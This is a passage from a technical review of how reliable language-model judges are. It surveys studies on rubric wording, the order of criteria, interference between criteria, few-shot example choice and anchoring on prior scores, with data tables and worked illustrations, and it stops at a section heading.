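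Hong and colleagues tested the method with a standard, a reversed and a paraphrased rubric. GPT-4o-mini scored argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0), essays by learners of English (DREsS) and summaries (SummHF). For comparison, it also used three other methods: scoring directly from the full rubric, scoring each quality separately (MTS), and AutoScore, in which one agent extracts evidence and another scores it.

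With the reversed rubric, agreement with human scores fell sharply for direct scoring and AutoScore, most visibly on ASAP 2.0, but hardly changed for RULERS. RULERS also had the highest agreement under all three versions of the rubric. The paper shows these results in a chart but doesn't give the values.

This is encouraging, but steady agreement with human scores can hide changes in individual verdicts, so it doesn't measure how much rewording affects them. The meaning of "reversed" is also unclear. The text describes reversing the order of criteria, but the printed example reverses the levels of a single criterion, clarity. The result may therefore concern score order, like the tests of Li and colleagues.

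The paraphrases also change the meaning slightly. In the standard example, a text that scores 3 "has some confusing parts", but in the paraphrase it is "mostly comprehensible despite minor ambiguities", which sounds like a better text. A careful judge could reasonably give the same text different scores under the two descriptions.

### Which step makes the difference

Hong and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. The table shows weighted kappa with human scores, again for GPT-4o-mini.

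| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.432 | 0.260 | 0.315 |
| MTS | 0.557 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| AutoScore | 0.465 | 0.288 | 0.199 |
| RULERS | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| RULERS without the quote check | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| RULERS without score alignment | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Score alignment contributes by far the most to agreement with people. Without it, RULERS does worse on ASAP 2.0 than direct scoring. Locking adds only 0.02 to 0.04.

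Hong and colleagues nevertheless credit locking for the stability when the rubric changes. The ablations can't confirm this, because they measure agreement with human scores rather than stability. To test the claim, Hong and colleagues would need to repeat the experiments on reversed and paraphrased rubrics with locking switched off.

Alignment could also explain some of the stability. If a reversed rubric made the judge stricter with every essay, refitting the alignment for that rubric would remove the shift, because the same 5% of essays would still get the top score. The shift would remain if the researchers kept the old fit, and the January 2026 version of the paper does not specify which they did. Alignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the paper lists some form of calibration for the other three methods too.

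Locking a checklist doesn't guarantee robustness to rewording. It keeps the checklist the same from one essay to the next, but an ordinary rubric prompt also stays the same. Robustness would require two phrasings of the source rubric to produce equivalent checklists. Because a language model writes those checklists, locking may only move the sensitivity from scoring to checklist creation. Evaluators could test this by compiling several paraphrases of a rubric into checklists and scoring the same texts with each one.

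### The order of the criteria

Evaluators often save money by asking a judge for several scores in one reply. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the criteria matters. Six open-weight judges scored news summaries on four criteria and short stories on six. The researchers rotated the list forwards and backwards so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position.

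A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The difference in mean score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest difference was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. A shift of that size would move many summaries across a release gate set at 4.

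The cause may be the neighbouring criteria rather than the position itself. When a list rotates from 1-2-3-4 to 2-3-4-1 and so on, criterion 2 always follows criterion 1 unless criterion 2 comes first. The prompt gave each criterion only a short description and did not describe the score levels, so the experiment does not show whether fuller descriptions would reduce the effect.

Averaging over different orders improved the correlation with human scores. It clearly helped in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with the same number of runs in a fixed order. The largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.29, for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

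This comparison controls for the number of calls, which Subasic and colleagues did not do when they averaged over wordings. But it used temperature zero, where repeating a fixed order mostly returns the same whole number, while averaging over different orders can give scores such as 3.5. So some of the gain may come from finer scores rather than from removing a bias.

### The other criteria in the prompt

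*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for a change in the verdict on one criterion when the rest of the list changes. It describes four ways to test for it:

- **Expansion:** judge a criterion alone, then with the full list.
- **Subsetting:** judge it in a short list, then in a longer one that contains the short one.
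- **Reordering:** shuffle the list.
- **Noise:** add criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

The experiments used three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations, each with its own checklist of items marked as met or not met. ResearchQA has scientific answers with criteria specific to each question, scored from 0 to 4. FLASK always uses the same three general skills, including factuality and readability, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four judges.

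| Change | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the full list | 0.887 | 0.720 | 0.701 |
| New order | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.703 |
| Unrelated criteria added | 0.892 | 0.726 | 0.694 |

Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the change. But that figure seems to apply to criteria judged one at a time, and replies that judge a full list are longer and may vary more.

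When Qwen3-32B moved from single criteria to the full list, 11% of its verdicts changed, and only 36% of HealthBench conversations kept all their verdicts. These two figures are consistent. With ten criteria per conversation and independent changes, the expected share of conversations without any change is $0.887^{10} \approx 0.30$. The interference is thus spread over many conversations rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones.

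Much of the effect of judging criteria together appears with only two criteria. On HealthBench, judging two together changed 10.5% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, and judging eight together changed 11.6%. On ResearchQA, the figures were 16.3% and 24.0%. Shortening a list from eight criteria to two would therefore help in some settings and do almost nothing in others.

Interference between criteria can leave the total score unchanged. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B judged an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. Scoring each skill separately, it gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it scored all three together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, even though two of the three scores changed.

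The simplest remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call, which keeps the other criteria out of the prompt but uses more compute. The paper's alternative is to train the judge. The judge evaluates all the criteria in one reply, and a slowly updated copy of the model processes each part of that reply with only the relevant criterion in the prompt. Training moves the judge's token probabilities toward the copy's, while a second objective preserves the reply's format.

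Training raised the share of unchanged verdicts from 0.774 to 0.914 for Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, but made no real difference for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench (0.887 before and 0.881 after). A judge trained only on ResearchQA also became more consistent on FLASK, a different dataset.

The method assumes that the verdict on a criterion scored alone is the right one, which is open to doubt. On HealthBench, the two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they scored the criteria together than when they scored them separately (0.773 versus 0.729 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.726 versus 0.702 for Llama 3.1 8B). After training, the agreement of Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts with GPT-4.1 fell to 0.731. GPT-4.1 is a model rather than a human standard, but this suggests that related criteria may also provide useful context.

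### Yes/no checklists and graded levels

With Qwen3-32B, verdicts appear far more stable on the yes/no dataset than on the two graded ones. But HealthBench and ResearchQA have longer lists of criteria than FLASK, so comparing lists of similar length is fairer. The next table shows the share of verdicts that were the same whether a criterion was judged alone or in a short list.

| Judge | HealthBench, yes/no, 4 criteria | ResearchQA, 0 to 4, 4 criteria | FLASK, 1 to 5, 3 criteria |
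|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.882 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.749 | 0.739 | 0.609 |

Agreement is 1 to 13 percentage points higher for HealthBench's yes/no labels than for ResearchQA's five-level scores. Some of this gap must be due to chance, because two labels match by chance more often than five do. On the full lists, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher for HealthBench with the two larger judges and higher for ResearchQA with the two smaller ones. The kappa values are not directly comparable either, because the kappa for graded scores is weighted and gives only a small penalty for a change of one level.

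Subasic and colleagues found a similar pattern. Yes/no verdicts were identical more often than graded ones (0.32 against 0.14) but had a lower kappa. Much of the advantage of yes/no answers seems to come from having fewer boundaries to cross, as with Bellibatlu and colleagues' coherence scores.

Simply cutting a graded scale down to two levels can introduce a different problem by making judges favour a level for its position in the list. Xu and colleagues measured this preference by shuffling the order of the level descriptions. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma-3-27B chose its favoured position about 59% of the time. Those two levels came from a graded rubric, so a middling text may have fitted neither. The preference should be weaker when the question has a clear answer, such as whether a reply mentions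 a drug's side effects.

How specific the criteria are may matter as much as the number of labels. All four judges were 6 to 13 points steadier on ResearchQA's question-specific criteria than on FLASK's general skills, although both use five labels and the ResearchQA lists were slightly longer. The texts also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier finding that judges are less stable on coherence than on factual accuracy.

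The best-supported design is therefore a set of specific criteria with fixed wording, each judged in a separate call. Yes/no answers will probably reduce the number of changed verdicts, but there is no good evidence that they make a judge more robust beyond the effect of having fewer labels. None of these experiments rewords a yes/no checklist. A direct test would write the same criteria as yes/no questions and as graded levels, paraphrase both, repeat each prompt, and compare how much rewording changes the verdicts after reducing the graded scores to two groups.

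Specific checklists can also be stable because they leave things out. *RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, tests responsiveness rather than robustness to rewording. It keeps the rubrics of the benchmarks HealthBench and WildBench fixed and damages the answers by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts at random, or adding irrelevant text.

Reversing meanings lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about -0.38 on HealthBench and -0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text lowered them much less. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by 25%.

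The problem may be the checklist rather than the judge. If the items cover only whether the answer contains certain information, padding violates none of them. HealthBench allows items that describe a fault, such as being too verbose, and an item like that could penalize padding. But if the judge scores all the items in one prompt, adding this item could also shift its verdicts on the others.

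## What few-shot examples do to a judge's scores

A few-shot example gives the judge a text and its correct score, and the judge has to infer the scoring standard from them. Examples can show the boundaries between labels and the format the reply should take. They can also change how often the judge gives each label, because a judge that has just seen three texts marked "yes" may be more likely to answer "yes".

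### Two example sets that disagree about a 4

Take the bare coherence prompt and the summary of the Mill Street bridge story that ends with the year the bridge opened. Its last sentence has only a loose link to the others. A lenient pair of examples might look like this:

```
Example summary: The library reopened on Tuesday after a flood.
Volunteers had dried most of the books. The café sells soup.
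Score: 4

Example summary: The library reopened on Tuesday. The café sells soup.
Volunteers had dried most of the books after a flood.
Score: 3
```

A strict pair might look like this:

```
Example summary: The library reopened on Tuesday after a flood.
Volunteers had dried most of the books. Two rooms remain closed.
Score: 4

Example summary: The library reopened on Tuesday after a flood.
Volunteers had dried most of the books. The café sells soup.
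Score: 3
```

The summary that ends with the café gets a 4 in the lenient pair and a 3 in the strict one. The bridge summary has the same kind of flaw, so a judge that follows the examples should give it a 4 after the lenient pair and a 3 after the strict one.

Suppose the judge's impression in the threshold model is 50 for the library summary with the café in the middle, 62 for the one with the café at the end, and 74 for the one about the closed rooms. The lenient pair then puts the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 in the range from 50 to 62, and the strict pair puts it in the range from 62 to 74. Rewording the instruction could still move the threshold within the range set by whichever pair is used, but not beyond it.

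For a release gate at 4, examples scored 3 and 4 should help more than extreme ones. Examples scored 5 and 2, like those in the sample prompt, leave a much wider range between them. That may be why Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that adding one perfect and one terrible example to a rubric barely changed how much scores varied between languages.

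| What the examples convey | Expected effect on the rewording cost | New variation when the examples change |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between labels | Falls, mostly for texts similar to the examples | Other texts or scores imply another boundary |
| Form of the reply | Falls only if some replies were unreadable | Little |
| Spread of scores | Hard to predict | The mix and order of labels shift the scores |

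Reply format probably matters little for current judges, since most judges in Bellibatlu and colleagues' coherence test always returned a readable score without any examples.

The last column needs a test of its own. If $A_{\text{ex}}$ is the share of items that get the same verdict under two example sets with the same instruction, the cost of changing the examples is

$$C_{\text{ex}} = A_{\text{rep}} - A_{\text{ex}}.$$

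A rewording test normally keeps the examples fixed, so it can't detect how much the scores depend on who picked them. A judge's scores could stay the same under every rewording of the instruction and still change a lot if someone else picked the examples.

### Examples and prompt sensitivity on general tasks

The claim that examples make models less sensitive to wording comes mainly from two 2024 studies, which tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 prompts for two multiple-choice datasets and gave them to four Qwen1.5 models with zero, one, three, five or seven examples. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt pairs in which only one prompt led to a correct answer. If nine prompts succeed and three fail, 27 of the 66 pairs differ, a share of 0.41.

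Sensitivity fell as the number of examples increased, most sharply from zero to one, and larger models benefited more. On one dataset, sensitivity fell even though accuracy barely improved. Each longer prompt kept the examples from the shorter ones, so the experiment did not test whether a different selection of examples would have changed the results.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, used a measure based on probabilities. If a model gives reply $y_j$ to prompt $x_j$, the measure asks how much less or more likely the same reply is under another wording $x_i$:

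$$\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)}\right|,$$

where $L_j$ is the length of the reply in tokens. They averaged this over all pairs of prompts. Even one example almost always lowered the result, and further examples added less.

Much of this gain may come from more consistent reply formats. The measure compares exact strings, so a switch from "B" to "The answer is B" counts as sensitivity even though the answer is the same. Without examples, changing the layout of a multiple-choice prompt affected all eight models more than paraphrasing it did. An example that shows the expected format could remove much of that variation, but a judge that already replies with a bare number has less to gain.

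Judging also differs from answering science questions in a more basic way, because an example can change what counts as a score of 4 but can't change which answer to a science question is correct.

### What judges gained from examples

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, gave judges the simple task of labeling another model's answer to a question as correct or incorrect. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and usually the source passage. The table shows the average correlation with human labels on 1,288 answers.

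| Judge | Original prompt, six examples | Two examples | No examples | No passage | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.795 | 0.762 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.819 | 0.820 | 0.765 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.854 |

All three judges agreed with people more when they had no examples than when they had six. Ho and colleagues suggest that comparing two short answers is too easy for examples to help. That could explain why examples didn't improve agreement, but not why they lowered it.

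A mismatch in the prompt could explain some of it. The examples left out the source passage to save space, while the items to be judged included it. Removing the passage from those items raised the correlations too, by 0.06 to 0.11. The passages may also have distracted the judges.

Ho and colleagues conclude that their judges are robust because the correlations varied little across the five prompts, with a variance of at most 0.0037 (a standard deviation of about 0.06). But individual verdicts can change even when the correlations stay steady. The study also included only one reworded prompt, so it can't show whether the examples made the judges more or less sensitive to wording.

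Examples did improve accuracy on harder judgements. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 3 models choose the better of two responses from RewardBench. The next table shows the largest model's results, averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

| Qwen 3 4B | Mean accuracy | Compute relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 79.1% | 1.00 |
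| Three examples | 82.2% | 3.74 |
| Five examples | 83.3% | 5.83 |
| Seven examples | 83.6% | 8.16 |
| No examples, with reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.82 |

Seven examples added 4.5 points but took more than eight times the compute, while letting the model reason first added 10.5 points with less than twice the compute. Most of the gain from examples came with the first three. The examples would need less compute if every call used the same ones and the software stored the processed text for reuse.

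The effect of examples varied by category. Seven examples raised accuracy by 9 points on difficult chat comparisons and by 7.5 on safety, where they even outperformed reasoning. On ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time, any number of examples slightly lowered accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues did not reword the instruction, so their results show how examples affect accuracy but not robustness to rewording.

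### When most examples have the same label

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) give the clearest evidence that a judge's examples can shift its scores. They used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. The judge saw only text. They changed the four examples in the judging prompt while keeping the answers fixed, with 200 from each of two datasets. Two annotators labelled the same answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

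| Labels in the four examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two yes, two no (another set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Three "no" examples did not cause the opposite error of rejecting too many answers.

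Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to answer "yes", so "yes" examples strengthen that tendency while "no" examples have to counteract it. They did not record the probabilities needed to test this. The one-sided pattern also comes from only one set of examples in each direction, and the set with three "yes" labels had a different mix of question types from the others. Testing a new set with three "yes" labels and the usual mix would show whether the labels alone caused the jump.

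Even so, at least 28% of verdicts on NExT-QA must differ between the two lopsided sets, because the acceptance rates are that far apart. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' factuality task, rewording the instruction changed about 6% of the judges' verdicts on average. The tasks and judges differ, but carelessly chosen examples can clearly do more damage than careless wording.

A higher acceptance rate can also make a judge look robust. At a rate of 86%, 76% of verdicts would match across two wordings by chance, compared with 51% at a rate of 55.5%. Examples that lead a judge to accept almost everything could therefore make its verdicts change less often under rewording, even as the verdicts get worse.

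Balancing the labels is an easy precaution, especially since people often pick good answers as examples. But people accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of these answers, so the balanced sets were also close to the true rates. It is unclear whether the examples should be half "yes" or mostly "yes" when 95% of a system's answers are correct, and the experiment does not cover scales with more than two labels.

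Even when the examples are balanced, individual verdicts depend on which ones the judge sees. The two balanced sets led to almost the same acceptance rate on NExT-QA, but the judge made 82 errors with one and 69 with the other, so at least 13 of the 200 verdicts changed.

Using only one example seems riskier. Across five random choices of a single example, the share of accepted answers on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Some of this range may come from the answers themselves, because the model that wrote them also saw the examples. With four examples, the range shrank to 4.2 points when the set with three "yes" labels was excluded.

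### Order and placement

Changing only the order of the examples can change the labels a model gives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten recent models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-level scale, with five examples per level. They arranged the 25 examples in four ways, including from most negative to most positive and the reverse. The share of ratings that changed under at least one arrangement ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33% for Llama 4 Maverick.

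A rating has more chances to change across four arrangements than across two wordings, so these figures don't measure the effect of rewording. Wang and colleagues also assumed that identical runs at temperature zero would give identical ratings, which providers' servers don't guarantee. They measured the variation between identical runs only at a temperature of 0.7, where up to 16% of ratings changed. The lowest figures for order might therefore be partly noise.

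Placement had a larger effect on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5% of its ratings when the examples moved from before the sentence to after it, or were split evenly between the two positions. Its accuracy fell by 26 points when all the examples came after the sentence. The safest choice is to use the same order and placement for all scores being compared.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, across five datasets. Cutting the examples from five per label to one made the ratings less dependent on order. Removing them raised accuracy by 7 points but made the model worse at following a reversed scale: the share of ratings that changed when the numbers swapped meanings rose by 7 points. Examples therefore do seem to help establish what a number means.

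However, the examples were a poor substitute for written definitions of each number. When the researchers kept the examples but deleted the definitions, the share of ratings that changed under reversal rose by 49 points. The model seems to have reverted to the usual meaning of the numbers, even with up to 25 examples showing the opposite.

### Judging with up to 128 examples

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, had GPT-4o rate answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings differed between two runs. The ratings became more consistent as the number of examples grew to 128, but only when each example included a score and a written reason. Adding questions and answers without evaluations made almost no difference.

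GPT-4o produced the scores and reasons in the examples itself, without seeing any examples. The method therefore makes the judge more consistent with its own earlier scoring, which may not match human standards. Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, and it solves most problems of this kind, so most of the example scores were probably high. If so, part of the gain may come from the judge mostly giving one or two high labels.

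Song and colleagues did not reword the instruction, so the gain is in repeat agreement only.

### A previous judge's score in the prompt

A number in the prompt can also influence a judge when it is not part of an example. Systems that revise a text until it passes may leave the score from the previous round in the next prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight judges and 20 fixed texts, scored from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In one version, the prompt labeled the text as a revision and included the attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it held no information about the text.

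Across about 185,000 usable replies, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with these additions. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.

It is less clear that the scores moved toward the number itself. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 switched from mostly 5 to 4 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Telling the judge to ignore the prior score removed that slope, but the average score still fell by 0.46, slightly more than without the instruction. Both the number and the statement that an earlier version had failed may have affected the scores.

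Labels had a similar effect. When GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for compliance, showing it a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% on messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly. Here the warning did prevent the drop in average accuracy.

A few-shot example also shows the judge a score before it gives its own, so the same pull toward a shown score could occur. But a prior score seems to be evidence about the text under review, and a judge can reasonably give a lower score to a text that someone has already rejected. An example's score belongs to a different text, which the judge can read and compare with the new one. A prior score is also easier to delete from the prompt, because an example needs its score to serve its purpose.

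Replacing an example with a better text while keeping its score at 4 would help show whether the judge learns a standard from the example or only shifts its scores toward the example's number. A judge that compares texts should become stricter, because the better text still gets only a 4, while a judge that only follows the number should score as before. Changing the example's score from 4 to 3 would not separate the two effects, because both should lower the scores of similar texts.

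## Rubric text and examples in the same prompt

Using both level descriptions and few-shot examples in a prompt might make verdicts less sensitive to the wording of the instruction, because the descriptions state a scoring standard and the examples illustrate it. But the two could convey much the same information, in which case adding the second would lengthen the prompt without making the verdicts much more stable.

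### Four prompts and one interaction

A two-by-two design can tell these cases apart. It has four prompts: a bare scale, a scale with rubric text, a scale with examples, and a scale with both. The researcher runs each one under several wordings of the instruction and repeats each wording unchanged, which gives four rewording costs. The numbers here are invented:

| Invented rewording costs | No examples | Examples |
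|---|---|---|
| No rubric text | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rubric text | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Rubric text alone lowers the cost by 0.05, and examples alone lower it by 0.08. If the savings simply added up, the two together would save 0.13 and the cost would fall to 0.07. Here it falls only to 0.10. The interaction is the difference between the joint saving and the sum of the separate ones:

$$I = (C_{\text{bare}} - C_{\text{both}}) - \left[(C_{\text{bare}} - C_{\text{rubric}}) + (C_{\text{bare}} - C_{\text{examples}})\right] = 0.10 - 0.13 = -0.03.$$

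A negative interaction means the benefits of rubrics and examples overlap. An evaluator who already uses examples would gain only 0.02 from adding a rubric, less than half the gain from a rubric alone. A positive interaction would mean each works better when the other is present.

Some overlap is almost unavoidable, because a rewording effect that is already small has little room to shrink. The rubric alone leaves 75% of the original effect and the examples alone leave 60%. If these proportions multiply, the two together should leave 45%, or 0.09, which is close to the 0.10 in the table. The overlap is therefore clear in points but almost absent in percentages, so a study should report all four values and not only the interaction.

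Interactions are also hard to measure. If the estimate for each cell had a standard error of 0.02 and the errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 0.04, which is larger than the effect itself. Using the same summaries in all four cells should reduce this error. The study should also report repeat agreement for each cell.

### How an example can relate to the rubric

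Whether the savings overlap probably depends on what the examples add to the descriptions. The coherence rubric used earlier gives a 4 to a summary whose order makes sense but that has one weak connection between sentences. Examples could relate to that rubric in four ways:

| Relation | Example in the prompt | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrates | The library summary that ends with the café, scored 4 | Shows how weak a "weak connection" may be |
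| Repeats | A faultless summary, scored 5 | Adds little to a clear description |
| Narrows | Three summaries scored 4, each with a weak last sentence | The judge may overlook weak links elsewhere |
| Contradicts | The library summary that ends with the café, scored 3 | The judge has to choose between two standards |

If the examples only repeat what the rubric says, the benefits of the two should overlap. If the examples illustrate the rubric, the combined benefit could be greater than the sum of the separate benefits, because the rubric gives the reason for a score and the examples show where the boundary lies.

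Examples inside a criterion can also narrow it. If a criterion asks for safety advice "such as" three specific warnings, a judge may treat the three as a complete list of requirements. The judging prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) guards against this with a rule that a response doesn't have to include every item that follows "such as" or "for example".

Contradictions are easy to create by accident, especially when different people write the rubric and score the examples. Here is the relevant part of a prompt that combines the coherence rubric with an example from the strict pair:

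```
3: The sentences follow a visible line of thought, but it breaks once or twice.
4: The order makes sense, but one connection between sentences is weak.
```

Example summary: The library reopened on Tuesday after a flood.
Volunteers had dried most of the books. The café sells soup.
Score: 3

Summary to rate: Engineers found cracks in the Mill Street bridge on
Monday. The council closed it the same day. The bridge opened in 1931.
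```

The bridge summary fits the description of a 4, but the example with the same flaw has a score of 3. The conflict is fairly mild because someone could call the café sentence a break in the line of thought, and a judge could then use the example to interpret the rubric. A judge could not do this if the example were a faultless summary with a score of 2.

A conflict like this could make a judge less stable than either the rubric or the examples would alone. Suppose the judge gives the bridge summary a 4 with probability 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another, and otherwise gives it a 3. Two runs with different wordings then disagree 54% of the time. But two runs with the same wording also disagree 45% of the time on average, so rewording adds only 9 percentage points. Most of the instability would appear as low agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt.

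### Which source models follow

Research on general tasks gives mixed evidence about whether instructions or examples influence models more. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, describes work by Gu and colleagues in which models relied so heavily on examples that they disregarded a detailed definition of the task. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller found that models can switch from following an instruction to following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction. Scores on standard capability benchmarks were poor predictors of which models would switch.

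Other results suggest that models do not always follow their examples. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* also cites a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, where randomly labeling the examples often made little difference. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, written definitions of a reversed scale mattered more than examples, but the definitions and examples agreed, so the experiments did not test which a model follows when they conflict.

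None of these studies tested a judging prompt in which the rubric conflicted with the scored examples. Until one does, the safest course is to avoid the conflict. An evaluator can hide the examples' scores, have two people score them using only the rubric, and drop any example whose score they don't reproduce. Smith and Kendall used a similar check for their nursing scales in 1963.

### Examples and context added to essay rubrics

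Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, give the most detailed evidence on adding examples to a rubric. Their judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and they used two kinds of text:

- **School essays.** The essays answer three questions from the ASAP dataset, one asking for an argument and two based on a reading passage. ASAP has an overall score for each essay, and a companion dataset, ASAP++, has separate scores for qualities such as organization and word choice.
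- **Responses to instructions.** For part of the InfoBench dataset, three experts rated five model responses to each of 50 instructions. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each requirement.

The judges scored the separate qualities under three conditions: all in one call, each in its own call, and each in its own call with three examples and more context. Some of the added context was scoring advice, such as an instruction for one essay question to score unfinished essays on the work the student had completed. Comparing the last two conditions therefore shows only the joint effect of examples and context.

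Huynh and colleagues did not fit a regression model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same texts. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The version they used also adjusts for ties. They tested differences by resampling the data 1,000 times and checking whether the resulting confidence interval excluded zero.

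They also measured what they call self-agreement, which compares a judge's overall scores with its scores for the separate qualities. In this comparison, one essay ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one. For InfoBench, the ranking depends on the share of requirements a response meets.

The table shows tau when the judge scores each quality in a separate call, before and after adding examples and context. For essays, the figures for agreement with people are averages over the four or five qualities.

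| Texts | GPT-4o with people | Llama with people | GPT-4o with itself | Llama with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, question 1 | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Essays, question 4 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| Essays, question 6 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| InfoBench | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.55 |

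On the essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose significantly for all 13 combinations of question and quality. Llama's rose significantly for two, fell for three and showed no clear change for the other eight. Neither judge changed significantly on InfoBench. Huynh and colleagues note that the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being judged, but the InfoBench examples came with different requirements from those the judge had to check.

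On InfoBench, asking the yes/no questions in separate calls made a bigger difference than adding examples. When GPT-4o answered them all in one call, its agreement with people was only 0.17 because it answered "yes" too often. Separate calls raised agreement to 0.46.

The overall scores on InfoBench test the effect of examples more cleanly, because only the number of examples changed, from zero to three. Agreement with people rose from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama, but neither rise was statistically significant. With only 250 responses, even a fairly large gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

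The original prompts for the essays' overall scores already had 10 to 18 examples, which Huynh and colleagues cut to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on question 1 and very slightly on question 4, but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on question 6. The examples for questions 1 and 4 came with explanations of their scores, unlike those for question 6. So the explanations may matter more than the number of examples, although the rubrics differed too.

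### Why these gains are not robustness to rewording

Kendall's tau depends only on ranking, so it would stay the same if a new wording lowered every score by one point.

Self-agreement does not measure robustness to rewording here, because asking for an overall score and asking for a word-choice score are requests with different meanings. Huynh and colleagues did not reword the instructions or measure agreement between identical runs.

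Higher self-agreement is not clearly an improvement either. GPT-4o's two kinds of score agreed with each other more closely than the two kinds of human score, which had a tau of 0.59 to 0.68 on the essays. The human scores came from different people, which could explain some of the difference.

The choice of examples could explain some of the rise. Each of the three essays for a question was high, medium or low on every quality. The judges may have learned from them that organization, word choice and the other qualities go up and down together, which would bring the separate scores closer to an overall impression. Examples with mixed scores, such as a well-organized essay with poor spelling, would test this.

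### Two more comparisons with a rubric already present

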